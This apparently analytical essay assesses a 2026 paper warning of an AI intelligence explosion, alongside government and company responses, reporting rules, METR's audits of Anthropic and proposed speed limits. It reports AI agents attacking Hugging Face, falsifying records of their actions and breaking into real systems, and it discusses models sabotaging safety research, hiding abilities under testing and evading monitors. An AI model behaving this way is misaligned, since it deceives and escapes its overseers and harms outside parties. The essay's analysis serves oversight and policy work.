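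Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of technology could preserve the balance. They cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. But a fixed delay matters more as progress accelerates. At today's pace in their worked example, software quality doubles every 4.5 months, so a developer with a four-month lead has software a little under twice as good as its follower's. As the pace increases, the leader completes its ninth doubling after about 17 months. If a follower takes the same path four months later, it has made between four and five doublings by then, and the leader's software is more than 20 times as good.

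The real delay could already be longer than four months, since the estimate compares released models and companies have better ones in-house. It could also shrink if followers learned to copy faster. Faster copying would help preserve checks on power, but it would also give dangerous abilities to more people who might misuse them.

No incident like the one at Hugging Face provides evidence of this third danger. For the claim that automation could make it easier to seize power, Chan and colleagues cite two works, one co-written by Winter and the other by Davidson, both among the 22 authors. The reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote it, but there is little outside evidence for it. Chan and colleagues also accept that AI could make the world more stable if it advanced most in fields where defence has the advantage.

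### Narrow skills and slow laboratories

Chan and colleagues also suggest that the effects might be milder if AI became superhuman first in narrow fields, such as mathematics and computer security, because society would have more time to respond. Even then, a system may need only skill at hacking and AI research to escape its operators and improve its successors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superhuman in general.

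The slow pace of experiments, supply chains and regulators casts more doubt on dangers that need new physical technology than on cyberattacks, persuasion or the loss of control over software, which it does little to prevent.

AI might help reduce these dangers by speeding up safety research and how societies make decisions. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI helped people find common ground in democratic debate. For safety research to benefit, AI would have to do that work honestly. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a system with undesirable goals could slow down or subvert alignment research, or approve safety experiments that waste resources.

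A company that knew about the problem could make up for the lost output by running more agents. If it didn't know, its researchers might drop a good safety method because the agent testing it reported that it had failed. And if the research was about monitoring AI, the company could end up with worse ways to detect the next problem.

AI may still greatly speed up safety research, as it did when Anthropic's agents outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem. But people had given those agents a clear score to aim for. Safety work without such a score may speed up less than the rest of AI research, because poor or dishonest results are harder to spot.

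### Is an explosion the right thing to worry about?

On 20 November Smith expressed growing scepticism that people concerned about AI safety should argue about whether an explosion is imminent. AI could be extremely dangerous without one, so a debate about pace may have the wrong focus.

Smith is most worried about people using AI to make biological weapons. In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), published on 4 December, Smith called this the most pressing issue facing humanity. Viruses and bacteria kill as a side effect of spreading, but a person could use AI to try to make one that is meant to kill. Smith takes the recent wave of cyberattacks as evidence that plenty of people would be willing to do this. That inference is weak, because cyberattackers can get rich from an attack, while someone who starts a pandemic could die in it. But very few willing people would be enough to start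 one. The risk also doesn't depend on AI research accelerating, and Naam had argued in September that no explosion was imminent.

The evidence on loss of control also supports Smith. Pistillo and colleagues say that the risks they describe don't depend on an explosion and could begin to appear now, though an explosion would make them worse. Chan and colleagues say that the gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an explosion when the July attack took place. They would probably concede much of this, because the first danger they describe is that an explosion would bring forward risks that advanced AI poses anyway.

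The objection is weaker for the danger to checks on power, because that danger depends far more on the acceleration than individuals' misuse of AI does. Without an explosion, a company or state with a four-month lead keeps roughly the advantage it has today, and its rivals have time to respond.

Even for biological weapons, the pace can determine whether defences are ready. A country that needs five years to build vaccine factories and ways to detect outbreaks early would have time if AI that could help design a pandemic virus arrives in ten years, but not if it arrives in two. But if such AI is only a year away at the present pace, the country will be unprepared with or without an explosion. Smith's objection is therefore stronger the closer AI already is to being dangerous.

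## What are governments asked to do, and why in advance?

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their research, develop ways to slow it down, and prepare society for the effects. They want this work to begin now because they expect an intelligence explosion to outpace legislatures. Most laws would come too late, though the quickest might not. California's SB 53 took about a year, while AI progress in their worked example takes 17 months to become ten times as fast. The case for acting early is strongest for reporting rules, which cost little and would supply evidence needed for stricter measures. A limit on the speed of AI progress has the weakest case, because nobody can yet measure that progress well enough to enforce one.

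### A law in 17 months

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. Laws, institutions, physical defences and other safeguards can also take years to build. Outsiders might not see it start, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

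The European Union's AI Act shows how slow lawmaking can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that the Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could not fine the developers of those models for another year. The 51 months from proposal to obligations are three times as long as the path in the worked example.

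SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, was much quicker. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The legislature had a head start, though, because it had passed a stricter bill in 2024 that the governor vetoed.

If legislators worked as fast as California's and started on the first day of the 17 months, their law would come into force in month 12, when progress in the example is nearly three times as fast as today. Regulators would then have five months before progress was ten times as fast as today. If legislators started only when the pace had doubled, a little over nine months in, the law would come into force in about month 21. The model breaks down before then, because it makes software infinitely good at 19 months.

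A year is therefore enough only if someone notices the start almost at once. But recently, METR dated the speed-up at Anthropic to October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. Once METR had staff inside the company, the assessment took less than three months. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because a new trend can't be seen in the data until there are several models, but governments could shorten the rest by arranging access to companies beforehand.

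The 17 months are only one scenario, and they count from full automation, which no company has reached, so legislators have some additional time. If returns to research effort are only slightly above 1, reaching the tenfold pace takes more than seven years, and even a law that took as long as the AI Act would be in time. But if the sudden growth of the workforce cuts the first doubling to a month, research reaches the tenfold pace in less than four months, which is too fast for any ordinary legislature.

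Measures that take effect only after evidence appears also need a trigger. Chan and colleagues don't propose one, and they leave defining the onset of an intelligence explosion to future work. METR's review left it unclear whether Anthropic had crossed even its own early-warning threshold. If a government tied emergency powers to a threshold like that, the company could dispute it in court while progress continued.

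### Acting after the start

A software-driven explosion would run in large data centres, and a government could cut off their electricity. That is a good reason to doubt that the window for intervening would close quickly, but most of what makes a shutdown usable has to be in place beforehand. Officials would need legal authority and would have to know which buildings to shut down. If they cut the power to stop OpenAI's research, they would also cut off its customers, unless somebody had worked out how to stop the research alone. They might also hesitate if they thought a foreign rival would carry on. If agents had already copied themselves to other computers, the power cut would come too late.

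A frightening incident might also get politicians to act sooner than any forecast would. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, accept that faster progress could galvanise reform, but warn that people in a hurry may choose restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. SB 53 probably passed so quickly because Californians had already spent a year arguing about its predecessor. A shock is likely to produce a better law if legislators have already had some of the debate.

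The hardest objection to answer is that early rules would rest on weak evidence. Three days before the warning, Cotra (2026) worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people who talk about auditing AI companies are "putting the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models behave better or has only taught them to pass the tests. Auditors can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what the numbers mean, but there is no comparable agreement on how to interpret evidence about AI risk.

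This is a strong reason not to write today's safety tests into law, since a model could pass them and still be dangerous. It is a much weaker objection to making companies report what they know. Without those reports, outsiders will find it hard to develop better tests, and the evidence will still be weak when governments need it.

Some people who expect superintelligence think the main task is to make the first such systems trustworthy, after which those systems can solve everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue against leaving so much for later, because they expect some problems to arise and some opportunities to pass before such help is available. One example is the problem of who controls the first superintelligent system, since whoever controls it would also be asking it for advice.

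### What companies would report

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider compulsory, standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. These would cover how far chips, data, training time and hard-to-automate tasks hold research back. They would also show how a company divides its research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI systems that do research. Economists need this breakdown to estimate *r* better. Governments would receive figures on AI's share of research contributions and on how fast algorithms were becoming more efficient, so that they could detect the start of an explosion. They would also learn how a company decides to give its AI systems a wider role, which important research decisions those systems take part in, who oversees them and what has gone wrong, so that they could judge the risk of losing control.

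Chan, Greaves and three colleagues had worked out the details in March. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures and recommend four as promising candidates for confidential reports to governments.

| Measure | What a rise could mean | What companies have to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes research decisions | People are handing over judgement as well as labour | Agree which decisions count, and survey staff each time they make one |
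| Attempts by AI to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | The systems need closer supervision | Define such attempts and build ways to detect them |
| Share of compute used to run AI internally | AI is doing more of the research | Build systems that classify what the chips are doing |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Chips are replacing people | Calculate it from their accounts |

The last of these is the easiest to collect but perhaps also the easiest to misread. A company that spends $8 billion on chips and $2 billion on staff has a compute share of 80%. If it doubles its spending on chips to train a larger model, the share rises to 89%, even if AI has taken over no additional research. The third measure helps to distinguish this case from one in which AI has taken over more research, because the new chips would be training a model instead of running AI systems that do research.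 For this reason, Chan, Padarath and colleagues say the measures work best in combination.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also propose several measures of what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 pieces of code a week, of which 200 need careful review, and people have time to review 150. The gap is 50. If the agents' output doubles, 400 pieces need review, and with the same staff the gap grows to 250. Better AI could narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes or by helping with the reviews. To find out whether the gap is growing or shrinking, companies could re-examine finished work and compare the number of defects at different levels of supervision. They expect this to take more effort than their other measures of oversight.

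A more direct test is to tell an AI system to sabotage research in a copy of the company's normal working environment and count how many attempts the monitors catch. This measures how well the monitors detect sabotage, but not how often a model would try it without being told to. The artificial setting may also change how the model behaves.

Companies will probably publish good benchmark results voluntarily, since those attract customers and recruits. But if AI working alone clearly outperformed teams that included people, a company might withhold that result for fear of causing alarm about unemployment or an uncontrollable explosion. Confidential reporting would help, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that it could use industry-wide totals. Those would protect trade secrets but could hide the acceleration governments are looking for. If one of four equally large companies doubled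 its pace and the others didn't change, the total would rise by only a quarter.

### The gaps in present law

Regulators usually learn about a product from users, competitors and the press once it goes on sale. They get none of these signals about a model used only inside the company that built it. Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules from 2025 deal with such models. Kwon did the work as a fellow at GovAI and also co-wrote the paper on the 14 measures, so the two papers are not independent assessments. However, the rules are public, so anyone can check the gaps that Kwon and Casper describe.

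| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What regulators receive | A gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it is "extensive", which the law leaves undefined | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; most serious incidents within 15 days | No register of the companies covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | In nearly the same words, with a link to New York required | Confidential quarterly risk summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours | No protection for whistleblowers |
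| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | A high-level safety framework; serious incidents | Detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |
| A proposed US federal act | Developers have duties, but the ban on unapproved use applies only to release | Code, training data and models, on request | Officials must already know whom to ask |

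The two state laws come closest to what Chan and colleagues want. But the laws' quarterly summaries describe the company's assessment of risk without including the underlying data, and neither law gives regulators a way to check them. The laws also don't specify indicators such as the share of research that AI does. Judging by Kwon and Casper's account, Anthropic could have complied with both laws without telling anyone how fast this share was rising.

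AI systems can also change a lot between quarterly summaries. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system's abilities may be substantially different, but the company may never have judged any single change large enough to disclose. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software becomes 16 times better in roughly the last three months, so a regulator might receive one summary before all of that improvement and the next one after it.

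The European rules are more flexible. They call for a new assessment when a model's abilities change, rather than on set dates, but the developer decides whether a change is big enough. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover AI that helps develop commercial models, though important boundaries in the Act remain untested.

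Companies also write their own rules under these laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" contains no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. A company needs some freedom to change its safeguards as the technology changes. But if Calvin has read the framework correctly, SB 53 can require Anthropic to explain how it handles the risk from internal use without committing it to any particular approach.

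### The Washington briefing

Chan and Manning met reporters in Washington on 29 September, the day after the paper came out. They spent most of the time on present problems, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Chan said that models the companies use internally hadn't necessarily had much safety testing and sometimes ran without safeguards. He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but didn't name any. He also said that the tests companies publish before releasing a model might not reflect how people use it.

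The companies have confirmed part of this. OpenAI's safeguards were deliberately off during the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's were off when its Claude models broke into other companies' systems during tests. But testers switch off such safeguards to learn what a model could do without them, so these incidents are weak evidence about the models that help with everyday research. Kwon and Casper's paper is more relevant to those models because it describes companies using "helpful-only" models, which are designed to comply with any request, in research and development.

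Manning said the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to modify the transcripts of their reasoning. The outside investigators found falsified records of actions, but no sign of attempts to falsify the reasoning.

Chan and colleagues propose that outsiders, such as accredited private auditors or a government body, evaluate AI systems before a company starts using them internally. Without such a requirement, a model can write code and run experiments for months before anyone outside the company tests it. The proposal would work best for systems with a clear date when internal use begins. Many don't have one, because staff start with a few trials, gradually rely on the system more, and keep changing it.

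An auditor who works inside the company could follow such changes as they happen. Chan and colleagues model this on nuclear power and banking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has examiners working in the largest ones. Chan and colleagues suggest the strongest rules for companies whose systems are the best at AI research or pass a set level of ability. A rule that covered only the leaders would stop applying to a company that fell behind, even if its systems kept getting more dangerous.

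### What METR could establish

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest example of this so far, and it shows that an outsider can find faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, but it accepted it because later tests, and the lack of reports to the contrary, suggested that the model couldn't do the research.

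The October review dealt with misalignment, the possibility that AI systems have goals that conflict with what people want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that widespread misalignment missed by its tests is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if a model misbehaved. A catastrophe would generally require several of these claims to be wrong at once, so the case is stronger than any one claim, unless a single problem undermines several of them. For example, a model that knew it was being tested might hide both its abilities and its goals.

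In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

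The reviewers' reason for agreeing will get weaker as models improve. If AI becomes able to do most AI research, as Chan and colleagues expect, nobody will be able to argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. The case for its safety would then depend on its safeguards and training, and the reviewers found the evidence on both inadequate.

The review also shows the value of access to unpublished material. Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they worked only from the report Anthropic had written and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they couldn't search the company for evidence the report had left out.

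An incident that Anthropic found in August shows why such a search matters. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The scan missed some transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic's staff found only while collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might have missed the fourth case for much longer if it hadn't had to prepare for METR.

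Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and that the company can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. It could still remove confidential information, and it removed a lot in November.

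In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Amodei had compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged the social ties and sharing a building with AI company staff.

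The point about authority is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor's power comes from the law, whereas Anthropic and the other companies can end METR's access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it was a pilot exercise in which all four took part. Still, Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement altogether, given what METR's reviews have found. A law could give evaluators secure access and publicly funded staff but not a reliable test for misalignment, so even a well-staffed regulator could for now reach only much the same kind of verdict as Jurkovic and colleagues did.

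### Speed limits and shutdowns

Reports and auditors would show governments what is happening but wouldn't slow it down. To do that, Chan and colleagues suggest letting companies continue development or deployment only if they meet certain conditions. A company might have to show that it monitors its automated research well, or consult more widely first. Governments could also limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, which Chan and colleagues call a "speed limit" in their summary.

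Enforcing a speed limit on AI development would require measuring its speed, and existing measurements disagree widely. METR's analyses of Anthropic's scores put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the legal limit were 1.5 times the old rate, Anthropic would be well below it on one analysis and at nearly double the limit on another. The company could also train its models to score lower on whatever test the law used. Limiting the chips a company uses for automated research would be easier to check, but every doubling of software efficiency would double the research those chips could do.

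Chan and colleagues also want closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, with emergency procedures and a way to pause particular AI research workloads. Pausing only those workloads would avoid most of the damage of cutting the power. But they are hard to identify, because a chip running an artificial researcher does much the same kind of computing as one answering a customer's question. Inspectors would probably need the company's records as well as access to its hardware. Operators would have to build and rehearse the pause system in advance, so it is one of the best examples of a measure that can't wait.

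Some tests and uses of automated researchers might have to take place on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, to stop a model from escaping or being stolen. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened because a test that should have been isolated was connected to the internet by mistake. They are good evidence for the proposal, and for checking that isolated networks really are isolated.

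Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing research at every company except one they favour. Even without an openly unfair law, an official with discretion over safety conditions could approve one company's monitoring in a week and ask its competitor for more documents. The competitor would find it hard to prove bias if the standard were as vague as "adequate". Precise published criteria would make favouritism harder, but they require measurements that don't exist yet. Until they do, governments have to choose between vague rules that officials can bend and precise rules that may measure the wrong thing.

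Governments could try to change the direction of AI research as well as its speed. Chan and colleagues mention tax incentives, prizes, access to computing power and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. These incentives could support safety research or treatments for neglected diseases. They interfere with companies less than any other measure meant to steer AI, but they would do little to restrain a company determined to race ahead.

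### Agreements between rivals

A country that slows its own companies may fear that a rival will overtake it. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare tools for verifying agreements before negotiating any. Inspectors would have to find out what chips were being used for, not just count them, because a software-driven intelligence explosion needs no additional chips. They would have to do this without learning the secrets of the companies or armies that own the chips.

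They also recommend sharing information about incidents, agreeing to report early warning signs, and running war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. A harder proposal is for governments to clarify whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated research. This is meant to avoid unexpected escalation, because each side is less likely to provoke the other by accident if it knows what the other would treat as a threat.

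This proposal fits badly with the one on incident sharing, because a government that expects threats or an attack when its AI progresses too fast has a strong reason not to report rapid progress. Deterrence also needs a threshold that both sides can recognise, and Chan and colleagues haven't defined the start of an explosion. A rival might mistake a large new model for the start of one. Sharing incidents and practising for a crisis seem safer first steps, because they can build some trust before either side has to make threats.

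### Preparing for the effects

The remaining proposals are preparations in case an explosion happens anyway. Chan and colleagues want governments to respond faster, partly by using AI in their own work, and to write emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and a loss of control. A loss-of-control plan would at least settle who can order a shutdown, whom to call, and how to communicate if attackers are inside the network.

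If governments use AI, officials could come to depend on systems whose oversight is still an unsolved problem, and abusing power could become easier. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI to follow the law, so that an official couldn't simply instruct it to do something illegal. They also suggest publishing key information about these systems, such as the documents that describe how they should behave, and buying AI tools that help branches of government check one another. Someone would still have to decide what the law requires when an AI system refuses an order, and a government could try to influence that decision in its favour.

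Citizens and civil society would get AI tools to detect, document and challenge unlawful uses of AI. They would need new models promptly, because one a year older than the government's would be of little use during an intelligence explosion. The same models might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, so governments would have to decide how widely to share them. Chan and colleagues don't say how they would resolve this conflict.

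They also want more public money for defences against misuse, such as better medical treatments and vaccines against biological threats designed with AI. Of their proposals, this one depends least on their forecast, because factories and stockpiles take years to prepare however fast AI progresses, and would also help against a natural pandemic.

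## What have governments and companies done since?

Little that governments and companies have done since 28 September looks like a reaction to the warning. Most of it continued earlier plans or responded to the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Chan and colleagues had asked governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow it down, and prepare society for the effects. The most direct attempt so far to slow the feedback loop has come from a company, Anthropic, which on 30 November put off training its next model by at least six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using new models for capabilities research. Forecasters think the training delay will postpone dangerous abilities by two or three days.

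The table compares the main responses with the paper's priorities.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Nearest priority | Connection to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| June onwards | US access to new models before release | Finding out | Began three months earlier |
| 3 October | US plan for incident warnings to China | Slowing and steering, which includes avoiding conflict | Similar talks took place in September |
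| 9 October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | None, but it affects what outsiders learn | None known |
| 13 October | Scientists' letter on containment | Slowing and steering | Hinton and Bengio signed both |
| 13 November | EU leaders discuss AI | Preparing society, slightly | Hinton took part |
| 18 November | Statement calling Anthropic unsafe | None | Criticises a co-author's employer |
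| 30 November | Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | Slowing and steering | Continues Amodei's September essay |

Other researchers have drawn on the paper more directly. For example, Pistillo and colleagues cite it in their November report on how companies are handing research over to AI.

### Washington and Beijing

Five days after the paper came out, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained to Axios about "alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community". Stan (2026), in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, connects the remark with other warnings, although it sounds like an answer to the paper. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called in September for slower work on the most advanced models, and Bill Gates had warned that AI could cause a billion deaths. The remark would be wrong as a criticism of the paper, because Chan and colleagues make a long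 list of proposals. A fairer complaint would be that they leave out some of the hardest details, such as what evidence should trigger emergency measures.

When asked about executives who want regulation, Bessent said, "Well, then they should slow down." That is a good retort to anyone who calls for a slowdown but keeps working as fast as possible. But it doesn't address the executives' reason for not stopping alone, which is that a competitor would take the lead. Bessent accepts the same reasoning for countries, since he also said that the United States must not lose its lead to China, which would shrink if every American company took his advice.

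According to Stan, the administration intends to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, so that both governments can act before a problem spreads. The plan closely resembles a proposal by Chan and colleagues, who recommend sharing information about incidents to reduce the risk of conflict and had their paper translated into Chinese. But the paper probably didn't inspire the plan, since Bessent had discussed rogue AI agents with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in September.

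The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as serious. On the day of the warning, Olson noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these are not known to have caused harm.

Incident warnings might also miss an intelligence explosion, because a company's research could become ten times as fast without any agent escaping. The paper therefore also recommends norms for reporting early signs of acceleration. Rivals would probably find these signs much harder to share, since they reveal who is ahead. Around the time the paper came out, Trump said he did not want an AI safety deal with China, so a limited warning system may be as far as his administration will go.

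### Thirty days before release

In June, before the warning, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable new models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now face a licensing system in practice.

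Officials got two models off the market without waiting for a new law, so they can move quickly when they want to. This weakens one part of the case for acting early. However, withdrawing a model from customers doesn't stop the company from using it for research, and could even free some chips for that research.

The framework also gives officials access too late for what Chan and colleagues want. If a company uses a model internally for four months and gives officials access for the last 30 days, the model has already contributed to about three months of research. Officials would learn little from testing the finished model about how much of that research AI did, or who supervised it.

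Outsiders will also struggle to detect the favouritism the paper warns of if they can't read the rules. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding information in early November.

By mid-September, members of both parties in Congress were promoting bills to restrict AI's progress, but President Trump strongly opposed the growing calls for regulation, according to the Chinese article *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (董静, 2026). Trump has also called warnings of AI doom a hoax. Even if Congress passed such a bill, regulators would need company data on automated research to enforce it.

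California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The case concerns the attack, not the automation of research, but it might make some of OpenAI's internal records public.

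### Hinton in Dublin

The leaders of the EU's 27 member states met in Dublin on 13 November for their first dedicated discussion of AI. They invited two outsiders: Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral. Hinton warned that humanity could be "toast" if people can't control AI, according to Burne's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (2026). Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) describes a discussion of how Europe could build up its AI industry while developing the technology responsibly.

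*EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the summit's agenda as funding, red tape and guardrails, with competitiveness at the top. There was little reason to expect much regulation from the meeting, which the Irish presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* presents as an occasion for open discussion and reflection.

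Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the EU was planning seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, and expected to raise about €30 billion for them. She estimated that Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological independence. But the leaders made no new binding financial commitments, and the gigafactory plan is held up by negotiations over the EU's next long-term budget, according to *Dublin summits advance Europe's role in Ukraine talks, expose AI challenges* (Zhao, Zhang and Gao, 2026).

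António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation on AI. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that the EU will return to AI in February 2027 and make its effects on society a central theme of that year's Social Summit. That is a small step towards the paper's third priority, preparing society. The computing centres don't directly serve any of the three priorities, although Europe might have less influence over an international agreement to slow down if it had no advanced AI of its own.

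Mid-February is about four and a half months after the warning. At the rate Chan and colleagues assume for the present, AI software doubles in quality once in that time. If progress stays at that rate, the delay probably won't matter much. But the AI Act could already give the leaders some of the visibility the paper asks for. They could have asked the Commission to settle how the Act applies to models that companies use only internally, but none of the reported results deals with this.

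### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei announced Anthropic's new measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company will start pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, for its next model in January, at least six weeks later than planned. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

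Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote the paper, so the paper may have had some influence on the announcement. However, Amodei presented the announcement as a sequel to the essay he had published 16 days before the paper.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, only 5 to 7% of its length. Such a small effect is plausible because researchers and their agents can keep testing ideas on smaller models while the large training run waits. When it starts, they can use the better methods they have found and make up much of the lost time.

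The delay could still be useful despite the estimate, because six weeks of security work might fix something that would otherwise have gone wrong. That could be worth far more than a two-day postponement. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to judge whether the work achieves this. As Mowshowitz describes it, the pause Christiano wants would end only once alignment and security had improved enough, whereas Anthropic has named a month for starting again.

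The 14-day wait, which Anthropic calls an experiment, may prove the more important measure because it directly slows the feedback loop. If a company puts a new model to work on research every three months, waiting two weeks makes each round about 15% longer. If the rounds ever shrank to two weeks, the same wait would double their length. The rule therefore has little effect at today's pace but would slow progress more as the rounds got shorter. By Ord's theorem, a minimum length for each round would also rule out infinite growth.

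But the wait applies only to new frontier models. A company could improve an existing model through many small updates and start using each one immediately. Anthropic would also have the strongest reason to abandon the rule just when it began to matter. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about half a month, so by then a company that waited two weeks could fall almost one doubling behind a rival that didn't.

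Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. A 14-day wait that every leading company had to observe could help in both cases, while a single six-week delay at one company helps much less.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had set out its position on self-improvement before the warning. It is still working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, although Pachocki wrote that no lab's safeguards were good enough for it to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. So OpenAI hasn't ruled out a self-improvement loop that runs without people.

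Pachocki then co-wrote a paper that recommends considering mandatory reporting and outside audits. Eleven days after it came out, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

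The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can have good reasons for talking to an evaluator and still break a rule about confidential information. Outsiders can't tell without the investigation's findings. Either way, the dispute exposes a weakness in voluntary evaluation. If employees have to guess how much they may tell METR, the cautious ones will tell it less, and METR may never learn what it missed. A legal duty to answer certain questions would leave less of that decision to employees and their employer.

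### Huang and Hinton

Five days before the paper appeared, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton sees a 10 to 20% risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades, a figure Huang called "not grounded on science". Hinton answered in the *Guardian* on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

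Huang is right that the 10% figure is a judgement, not a measurement. The bus comparison doesn't answer this, because a passenger would want to know where the figure came from. But it does show that the exact figure matters less than Huang suggests, since most people would also refuse to board at 1%. Slowing AI could delay medical cures, though, which is a greater loss than a missed bus ride.

Hinton added that, not long ago, people thought rogue agents communicating among themselves belonged in science fiction. "And it's all happened," he said. The July attack supports his point, although it falls far short of the extinction he and Huang were arguing about.

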